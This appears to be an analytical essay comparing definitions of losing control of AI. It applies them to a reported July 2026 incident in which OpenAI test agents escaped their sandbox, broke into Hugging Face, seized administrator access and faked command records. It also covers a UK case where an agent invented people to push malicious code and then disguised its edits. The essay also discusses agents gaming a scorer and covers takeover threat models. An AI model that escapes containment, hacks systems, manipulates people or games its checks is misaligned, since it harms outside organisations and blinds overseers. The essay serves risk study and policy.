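|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Few or none, then one far worse than any before | Many, with the worst getting worse step by step |
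| Attempts to escape control | The systems that succeed have no record of failed attempts | Clumsy attempts fail for years before one succeeds |
| Behaviour in tests | It differs more and more from behaviour in real use | It remains a fair guide to behaviour in real use |
| Fixes from earlier models | They seem to work, then many fail together | Most carry over to stronger models, with repairs |
| Pace of AI progress | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Doublings take about as long as before, or longer |
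| Emergency drills | Staff do well until shortly before the failure | Results get worse over years |

The record so far looks more like gradual failure. AI systems have cheated, deleted data and broken rules in ways that people noticed, often long before the systems could have done anything catastrophic. But defenders of the treacherous turn would expect this from systems that are too weak or too careless to hide what they are doing, and would expect such incidents to become rarer as systems improve. A fall in the number of incidents would therefore be hard to interpret. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated far less often than several other companies' models, which could mean either that it behaves better or that it is better at recognising tests.

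Researchers could separate these explanations by giving successive models fully realistic opportunities to break rules and comparing the results with those from obvious tests. If the results diverge more with each model, the treacherous turn becomes much more plausible. If they stay similar, it becomes less plausible, although a sufficiently capable model might recognise both kinds of test. Looking inside the network would then help, because a model's neurons might show that it had recognised a test even if it wrote nothing about it.

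The speed of AI progress is easier to check. A few more doublings, which will take about a year at the current pace, should show whether doubling times are shrinking. If they clearly are, institutions will have less time to learn from each failure, even if there are plenty of warnings.

Companies can also measure their own margins without settling these questions. The storage company could have run a monthly drill in which it started a harmless copy of the deletion without telling the staff and timed how long they took to stop it. By day 100 it would have known that its margin had shrunk from 75 minutes to 34, with four months left to act.

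## One incident judged by each definition

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions because investigators have described it in such detail. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

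### From a missing file to an attack

The trouble began in training on May 12, two months before the attack, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in an internal store of software packages that many agents used, asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and on June 26 they gained administrator access to the store.

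One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages. They also blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board when tests resumed on July 7.

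The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems. In each, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards.

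The test includes 198 problems that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's testing, some of which are unintentionally impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible problem used the rebuilt store to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

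Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right flag for any problem, although many news reports described the attack as a search for the answers. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating. Most of their later work went into trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags.

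One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but teach the group something. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited Hugging Face's servers to read private files and then to run their own commands. About 700 agents took part, most of them trying to learn how the scorer worked. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also copied private data and four private code repositories.

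### When each company noticed

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI continued the test |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | No further attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
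| July 19 | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the test |
| July 20–21 | Lost their access | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and announced it |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses language models to pick out real threats. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer that might have lost data. OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

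The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI had detected a problem but didn't respond in time to prevent this harm.

On July 20 staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Staff also blocked ExploitGym, cut off the research environment's outbound internet access and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By July 23 OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights, but on July 29 it shut down one more version it had since found. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause covered only some aspects of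 training. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### What the inquiry could not check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their inquiry to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. They didn't investigate the events in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19 or how well staff responded. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They say they disclosed any important removals, and they acknowledge a gap about how OpenAI trained the main model.

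The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was far too much to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

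They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but really ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but better ones would be harder to find.

The dates and scale of the attack are fairly certain, since they come largely from computer records. The agents' motives are less certain. The main source for what happened before and after the period of the inquiry is OpenAI's own report, which the investigators didn't verify. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the company's report for including essentially no reasoning from its models or employees. The report doesn't explain, for example, why the staff on call let the test continue on June 27.

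### The verdicts

These verdicts concern OpenAI's control over the agents it was training and testing, from May to July.

| Definition or ability | Verdict | Does the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| No way back | Control not lost | Yes |
| Reliable direction, if one failure is enough | Control lost | Yes |
| Reliable direction, if every ability must fail | Control probably not lost | No |
| Apollo's three grades | Probably a deviation, certainly not strict loss | No |
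| Erosion of human influence | Not shown | No |
| Shutting down | Kept, but used late | Yes |
| Steering | Lost during the test | Yes |
| Understanding | Lost at the time, partly regained later | Partly |
| Correcting | First attempt failed, later ones unproven | No |

**No way back.** OpenAI stopped the agents and took back its systems within days, at a cost that was high but not extreme for such a large company. For more than a week it didn't know that it needed to act, but it could have ended the test at any time. The incident therefore doesn't count as loss of control, whether the definition requires "no clear path" to regaining control or only an extremely costly one. It would count if an agent had copied its model to a computer that nobody could find, but OpenAI's report mentions no such copy.

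**Reliable direction.** The agents broke the rules of the test and got out of their sandbox, so OpenAI could not reliably direct or constrain them. If losing one ability is enough, OpenAI lost control under both the EU Code's definition and the UN panel's. If every ability must be lost, the verdict depends on whether OpenAI could reliably stop the agents. It stopped them when it tried, but it took five and a half hours to begin and missed one version of the model for days. Neither definition specifies how fast or complete a shutdown must be to count as reliable.

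**Apollo's three grades.** The incident was clearly not a strict loss. To be a bounded loss, it would have had to cost about $1.4 billion. The two-week pause alone would have cost OpenAI that much only at $100 million a day, which seems unlikely for a partial pause. But OpenAI's report gives no figure, and a full estimate would also have to include the cost of rebuilding OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face's losses. If the incident was a deviation, Apollo wouldn't call it a loss of control. Deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, though, and these agents found a new way onto the internet two days after OpenAI had rebuilt the store.

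**Erosion of influence.** The agents bypassed restrictions that people had set, so the incident is closer to active than to passive loss of control. There were some signs of dependence on AI. OpenAI let tens of thousands of agents work for days without watching most of what they did, and both Hugging Face and the outside investigators needed AI to analyse the attack afterwards. But erosion is a trend, and we can't tell from one incident whether people are gradually losing influence over AI companies or anything else.

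**Shutting down.** OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27 and chose not to. When it did try, it succeeded, and its report describes no agent that tried to prevent its own shutdown. However, OpenAI did not end the attack by itself. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was or whether anyone intended it.

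**Steering.** The agents pursued a goal that was related to the one OpenAI gave them but different from it. Under its instructions, each agent was to use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used any other method. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. More than 90% of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began took part. This conflicts with LeCun's defence that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and with Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, which describes their behaviour as "obedience, not rebellion" because they were trying to complete an assigned task.

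OpenAI may be able to recover much of this ability. In its later experiments, the software and standing instructions it uses in its products made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, and they don't show how a model would behave with other opportunities to cheat.

**Understanding.** OpenAI neither predicted the attack nor recognised it while it was happening, mostly because it failed to read evidence it already had. The agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, and OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

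It can now explain some of what happened. Its review found that training had rewarded agents for cheating and for exploiting their surroundings. In at least one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common. Nobody has established whether the agents would have done something worse had they thought it would help, since the outside inquiry didn't cover that.

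**Correcting.** Staff fixed one flaw on July 6, but the agents had found another by July 8. Erasing the old messages didn't remove the habits the model had learned in training. On July 19, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then locked away the main model, which stopped it but didn't correct its behaviour. The company has since planned more monitoring and new training against this behaviour, but its August report came too early to show whether these measures work.

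Judged by the four abilities, the control loop failed because OpenAI didn't understand what it was seeing well enough to use its working off switch in time.

### How others classified it

Stuart Russell called such cases "significant loss of control events". In remarks reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he said the agents broke into Hugging Face, then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI. Agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's machines, so the company lost control in the sense that it couldn't constrain the agents. But OpenAI's report doesn't show that they took over a large part of the company. According to the report, the incident didn't affect customer data or products, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems was separate from the one on Hugging Face.

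Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, went further in a personal post. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was struck by the number of agents, their cooperation and their willingness to sacrifice their own results. She thinks agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. Newer models might then join it and help conceal it, until the agents controlled the company and the development of its future systems.

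Cotra was estimating how far AI behaviour has moved towards a catastrophe, so her view is compatible with the verdict that control was not lost in the binary sense. Her "halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance. The agents in July put their effort into fooling a scorer and made little attempt to hide from people. Cotra finds this concerning because she thinks they could easily have tried to hide if they had wanted to. It also means the incident provides little evidence about how well hiding would have worked.

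The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that stopping the agents "is no assurance" that people can keep control of more capable ones. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory. These closely match the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report*, but each is a matter of degree. For example, the agents were capable enough to break into two companies, but not to stop people from taking their systems back.

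The panel's brief treats the incident as a warning about one way of losing control, but the incident seems to meet the panel's own definition if the failure of one ability is enough. The panel is right that success against these agents doesn't guarantee success against better ones.

Others, including LeCun, saw mainly a security failure. The panel partly agrees, and its first lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the signals the company missed or failed to act on.

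John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls incidents like this an alignment problem but doubts that they amount to "rogue AI". In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, he says that AI which people can no longer control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass", which matches the binary verdict. He also suspects companies of using such incidents to advertise how capable their systems are. That is a fair reason to distrust OpenAI's publicity, but Hugging Face detected the attack independently, and outside investigators examined the transcripts.

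The agents tried to get out because they were misaligned, and they succeeded because security was poor. OpenAI could have prevented this attack by fixing either problem, so people who blame security and people who blame the models may both be right. They disagree more about the future, because better sandboxes would be enough only if they improved as fast as the agents' ability to escape them.

In October, three American agencies introduced a narrower term, "control incident". According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, they define it as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. The July attack clearly qualifies, so officials can record it and respond to it without first deciding whether anyone lost control.

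### A similar case in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later in July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents already had internet access, so they didn't need to break out. In one respect, though, they behaved worse than OpenAI's agents. One agent invented several people and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

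AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, whereas OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin. But AISI's alert came on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned actions began on July 25. AISI's general security monitoring detected the agent only because the agent used an anonymity network, and nobody was watching the test as it ran.

Most of the verdicts are the same as for OpenAI. AISI could regain control and could stop its agents, but it failed to steer some of them. On Apollo's scale the incident is more clearly a deviation, because it did no known harm. AISI regained some understanding quickly, but it still can't say when the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. Making the limits of the test clearer may prevent a repeat if the agent thought these people were part of the exercise, but may not be enough if it knew they were real.

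## What each definition counts as evidence that catastrophe is inevitable

The July attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control under some definitions and not under others, so people can use it to support opposite conclusions about the future. A pessimist might argue:

1. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents in July, so it lost control of them.
2. Loss of control is a situation with no way back.
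3. So there is no way back, and catastrophe is only a matter of time.

No single definition makes both steps true. The first step is true under the UN panel's definition, if one failed ability is enough. The second is false under that definition because people can lose control and get it back, as OpenAI did within days. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* makes the second step roughly true, but the first is then false because OpenAI never lost control in that sense.

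An optimist might argue:

1. Loss of control is a situation with no way back.
2. Nothing of that kind has happened.
3. So nobody has lost control of AI, and there is no risk.

This argument uses one definition throughout, but only the first half of its conclusion follows, because the premises cover only what has happened so far. Similarly, engineers in San Francisco still design buildings to withstand an earthquake as large as the one in 1906, even though the city has gone more than a century without one.

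Few people make either argument in full, but a reader can easily fill in the missing half. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Meta's Alexandr Wang that humanity may lose control of superintelligent AI, alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Hinton's estimate is alarming, but it leaves an 80–90% chance that humanity won't be wiped out by AI. Wang urges the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and strongly believes that a good future is possible.

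"Inevitable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a catastrophe is certain whatever people do, or that it is certain only if they carry on as they are. Someone who believes the second can still hope to prevent the catastrophe.

### How complete control has to be

Some arguments for inevitability don't depend on mixing up two definitions. Roman Yampolskiy, who has publicly put the chance that AI will destroy humanity above 99%, argues that full control of an AI system is impossible, partly because people can't fully predict what it will do. He concludes that control must eventually fail for good, because a superintelligent system would make an enormous number of decisions and a single bad one could do irreversible harm.

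The doubtful step is from incomplete control to eventual catastrophe. Nobody fully controls a horse or a nuclear power station. A bank can't predict every trade its traders will make, but it can limit how much each can lose. Yampolskiy could answer that a clever enough system would get round any limit, as people sometimes do. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, hid from his managers the losses that destroyed the bank in 1995. This is a serious reply, but most banks have not collapsed because of their traders.

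How much the incompleteness matters depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions a day, and each has a one in a trillion chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 0.1% over a day, 31% over a year and 97% over ten years. If the chance per decision is a thousand times smaller, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.04% over a year and 2% over fifty. Control is incomplete in both cases, so a proof that complete control is impossible applies equally to both and shows only that the chance is above zero.

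The calculation also treats the risk from each decision as independent. But a system with bad goals might make thousands of dangerous decisions, while one with good goals might make hardly any. The risk would then depend much more on which kind of system developers built than on how many decisions it made.

Yampolskiy's standard also affects what counts as evidence. If control has to be complete, people have never controlled AI or anything else, so each new failure only confirms what should already have been clear. Under a weaker standard, where people only need enough control to recover from mistakes, losing control would be very strong evidence of danger, but his proof doesn't show that this will happen.

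OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts part of his case. The company writes that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. But it concludes that developers should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

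Even if Yampolskiy is right about systems far beyond human understanding, people could still avoid the catastrophe under such a limit by not building them. It is less clear that companies would respect the limit. OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI, and complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards.

### Living in a state of vulnerability

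Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without starting from superintelligence. They argue that economic and strategic pressure will push society into their "state of vulnerability", in which misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. Once society is in that state, they argue, one of these will very probably occur eventually.

Malfunctions are hard to rule out because people usually learn what one looks like only after it happens. For example, when users asked early GPT models about one rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues call every deployment "a roll of the dice" because each change to a system or its surroundings can cause another unexpected malfunction.

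They map what could happen next as a branching diagram and propose that most of the paths lead to loss of control. But the number of paths doesn't show how likely each one is. A lottery ticket can win or lose, though losing is much more likely. They also reach the pessimistic branch partly as a precaution, because they think people should assume a malfunction will happen if nobody can prove that it never will. That is a sensible rule for planning, but it isn't evidence of how likely a malfunction is.

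The paper defines a state of vulnerability as one in which a trigger is sufficient to cause loss of control, but it also says good safeguards could hold off that loss indefinitely. These claims are in some tension, because if a system malfunctions and the safeguards contain it, the malfunction was not sufficient. Whether loss of control is inevitable depends on how often safeguards fail and how that rate changes over time.

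How the yearly risk changes matters because a risk that never reaches zero does not necessarily add up to certainty. Suppose the chance of a permanent loss of control is 1% in the first year. The table shows three ways the risk could continue after that.

| Yearly chance | Total over 100 years | Total if it continues forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter of 1% and so on | 5% | 100% |
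| Halves every year | 2% | 2% |

The first total comes from compounding a 99% yearly chance of safety over 100 years, which leaves a 37% chance of getting through the century. In the second row, disaster is certain eventually, but its probability would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach 50%. In the third row, people face some risk every year forever, but the loss will probably never happen.

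So catastrophe is certain to happen "sooner or later" only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, and that conclusion is useful only if the sum becomes large within a period people care about. The yearly chance could fall if people learned from failures faster than AI systems became more powerful, much as flying became safer while airliners grew larger. It could also rise. If it started at 0.1% and doubled every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be 72%.

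Years without a catastrophe reveal only very slowly which pattern applies. If someone starts out thinking that the yearly chance is equally likely to stay at 1% or to halve every year, then after ten years without a permanent loss of control they should still put the probability that it stays at 1% at 48%, because ten such years would be unsurprising under either pattern. The record is even less informative about human extinction, since anyone who looks back at history will find that it has not happened yet, however great the danger was.

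### The same forecast under three definitions

Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" for both bounded and strict losses, and a bounded loss starts at about $1.4 billion in damage. Ordinary software has already caused more than that. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. If "loss of control" includes AI accidents of that size, their conclusion is very plausible, but it isn't a prediction of catastrophe.

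The yearly chance of losing control depends heavily on which grade of loss is counted. In an invented example, AI systems cause 100 deviations a year, one in 1,000 deviations becomes a bounded loss, and one in 100 bounded losses becomes a strict loss. The yearly chance of a strict loss is then about 100 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

| What counts as loss of control | Expected number in 50 years | Chance of at least one |
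|---|---|---|
| A deviation or anything worse | 5,000 | practically 100% |
| A bounded loss or worse | 5 | 99% |
| A strict loss | 0.05 | 5% |

Two people using different definitions of loss of control could agree on every number in this forecast, yet one could correctly report that loss of control is practically certain and the other that it probably won't happen. A newspaper quoting both could mistake this for a disagreement about the future.

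The 5% is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the number of deviations grew by 10% a year and nothing else changed, the chance of a strict loss within 50 years would be 69%. If the number stayed at 100 and people became better at containing failures, halving both rates of escalation, the chance would be about 1.2%.

Even the number of deviations is hard to interpret in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

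Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which makes such incidents look about 2,600 times rarer. But the first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. A model without internet access can't break into a distant company's computers, so millions of transcripts from models without it provide little reassurance about models that have it. Forecasting future incidents would require knowing how many opportunities AI systems will have to cause them, and companies keep giving these systems more.

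### When small failures predict large ones

The forecast above assumes that a steady share of small failures grows into large ones. People in industrial safety have argued about a similar assumption for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in the same proportion.

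Critics reply that major accidents often have different causes from minor ones. A factory can cut its injuries by fixing handrails and mopping floors without making an explosion any less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An inquiry led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

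But American investigators found that the unit that exploded had released flammable material from the same stack in eight serious earlier incidents, and that operators had overfilled its tower during most startups. Those releases were much better evidence of the danger than the number of twisted ankles at the refinery, which had almost no bearing on it. Small failures predict large ones when they have the same causes, and a ratio that mixes all kinds of accident can hide this connection.

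For AI, the question is whether the cause of a minor incident could produce a disaster in a more capable system with more access. A chatbot that invents a refund rule because its instructions are out of date probably isn't an early version of a catastrophe. An agent that escapes from a test and hides what it did might be, because a more capable agent that behaved the same way could do far more damage.

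The same behaviour can also have different causes. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. If Claude attacked real systems only because it believed those instructions, better-designed tests might prevent a repeat. If it would have attacked them anyway, the problem could appear in ordinary use.

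METR wants companies to investigate incidents in this way. Its proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, is for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. Investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and find out whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances. They might also retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

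METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The number alone can't support a forecast. Developers might fix the problem if one bad training practice caused all 44 incidents, but if the incidents had many unrelated causes, removing one would leave most of the danger in place.

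### What the evidence supports so far

The review of 19 studies by Uuk and colleagues gives little support to either pessimists or optimists. They rated each study on whichever of the eight properties it covered, giving 25 ratings. Of these, 20 were evidence for the property and five were evidence against it. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with six of seven ratings in favour. Situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible" and was the only property with more evidence against it than for it.

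They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible" and none "highly plausible", largely because most of the studies used artificial situations and many prompted the model towards the behaviour under study. A stricter reviewer would have lowered five of the six to "speculative", while a more generous one would have raised agency (the ability to plan and act without help) and strategic deception to "highly plausible".

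The finding on situational awareness already looks out of date, because the one study with strong evidence against such awareness tested models much weaker than today's, which often recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues also left out passive loss of control, so their review is not evidence about whether people will gradually lose influence by delegating too much.

They consider the argument that the lack of a catastrophe so far means there is plenty of time, and answer that this depends on whether safety research keeps up with capabilities. They expect it to fall behind without a deliberate effort, because capability research gets vastly more money and faces fewer obstacles. They also point out that weak findings about current systems can't refute theories about much stronger ones. Strong findings about current systems couldn't fully confirm those theories either.

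Reviews of particular models have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophe. The report treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, as someone using the binary definition would. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected as "very unlikely", but considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on the absence of such misalignment.

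Outside reviewers also found the case weakest there. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

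The review was fairly light. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, their reasoning shows why an optimist shouldn't rely on the word "low". If limited capability keeps people safe, that protection weakens as models improve. A pessimist can't rely on the review either, since failing to rule out misalignment is very different from finding it.

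Expert estimates also depend on the question's wording. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked one group how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%.

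The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because every catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. But mentioning control seems to have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar effect in 1983, when people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

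Both medians in the survey were far from certainty but too high to ignore. The survey is now too old to show what researchers think about the risk, but its wording effect is still a good reason to check which question a forecaster answered, especially if the question contained the words "loss of control".

### Two views of what stands in the way

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, though people often describe them as saying that doom is inevitable. They want governments to agree to stop its development, and they think such an agreement could work. A treaty that held would make them much more hopeful about the future without giving them a reason to change their thesis.

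They also think the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. We can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without predicting the path of each molecule. Similarly, they claim to know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but not how. The comparison helps explain their confidence, but the prediction about ice is based on many past observations, and no one has ever observed a superintelligence.

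On this view, the calculation that gave a 5% chance of a strict loss leaves out the main danger. A superintelligence could cause a strict loss directly, without small failures first escalating through a bounded loss. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone builds one within 50 years and a 90% chance that it then kills everyone. Including this raises the chance of a strict loss from 5% to about 31%. The increase comes from a kind of event that has no track record.

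This makes their view hard to test. The July attack supports their premise that developers can't reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. But if developers contain such agents for years, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that none of those agents was strong enough to win. A theory should count as evidence against their view if it predicts what goals a training method will produce, before anyone tests the model, and stays accurate as models become much stronger. That standard is demanding, but appropriate if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how hard the problem is. At present, developers mostly have to train a model and then test it to find out what goals it has.

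Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise the assumption that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They say the chief executives of AI companies share this assumption with some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI progress. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from any change. They expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on AI capabilities.

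Kapoor and Narayanan had gone further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They considered superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and warned that drastic measures against it could do serious harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They didn't claim to know what would come after the period they described.

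In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the experiment regularly, so new results could contradict their view fairly soon.

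They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover. In the earlier example, resilience would halve the rates of escalation. Better-protected power grids and hospitals would keep some incidents from becoming disasters, even if they didn't reduce the number of rogue agents.

The weakness of this view is that some dangers don't depend on society adopting AI. Hospitals may take years to change how they work, but the July agents broke into Hugging Face without any such change. A system that took over an AI company's research could become much more capable before most organisations had started to use it. Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that greater capability leads automatically to catastrophe, but less reason to think that AI companies will keep control of their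 systems.

So the two sides could agree on everything that happened in July and still disagree about how much a far more capable system would need from the rest of the world. If it needed factories, money and human help for years, people would have many chances to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to get what it needs before anyone can react.

### What should change someone's mind

An event is evidence of coming catastrophe only to the extent that it is more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and then an agent escapes from a badly built sandbox. If they think the escape was certain to happen if catastrophe is coming and 80% likely otherwise, they should raise their estimate to only about 12%. Suppose instead that a system survives for months while several governments try to remove it. If they think that was 50% likely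 if catastrophe is coming and 5% likely otherwise, their estimate should rise from 10% to about 53%.

In the table, "inevitable" means very likely if people carry on roughly as they are now. The evidence that should change someone's mind depends on which kind of loss of control they mean.

| View of control | Would raise belief that catastrophe is inevitable | Would lower it | Shows little either way |
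|---|---|---|---|
| Lost only when there is no way back | A system survives long, serious attempts to remove it | People regain control from stronger and stronger systems in realistic drills, or enforce limits on what anyone builds | Ten years without a permanent loss |
| Lost when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system | Serious failures with the same cause keep returning after fixes, in more capable systems | Failure rates in real use fall faster than the number and access of agents grow | One agent leaves a weak sandbox |
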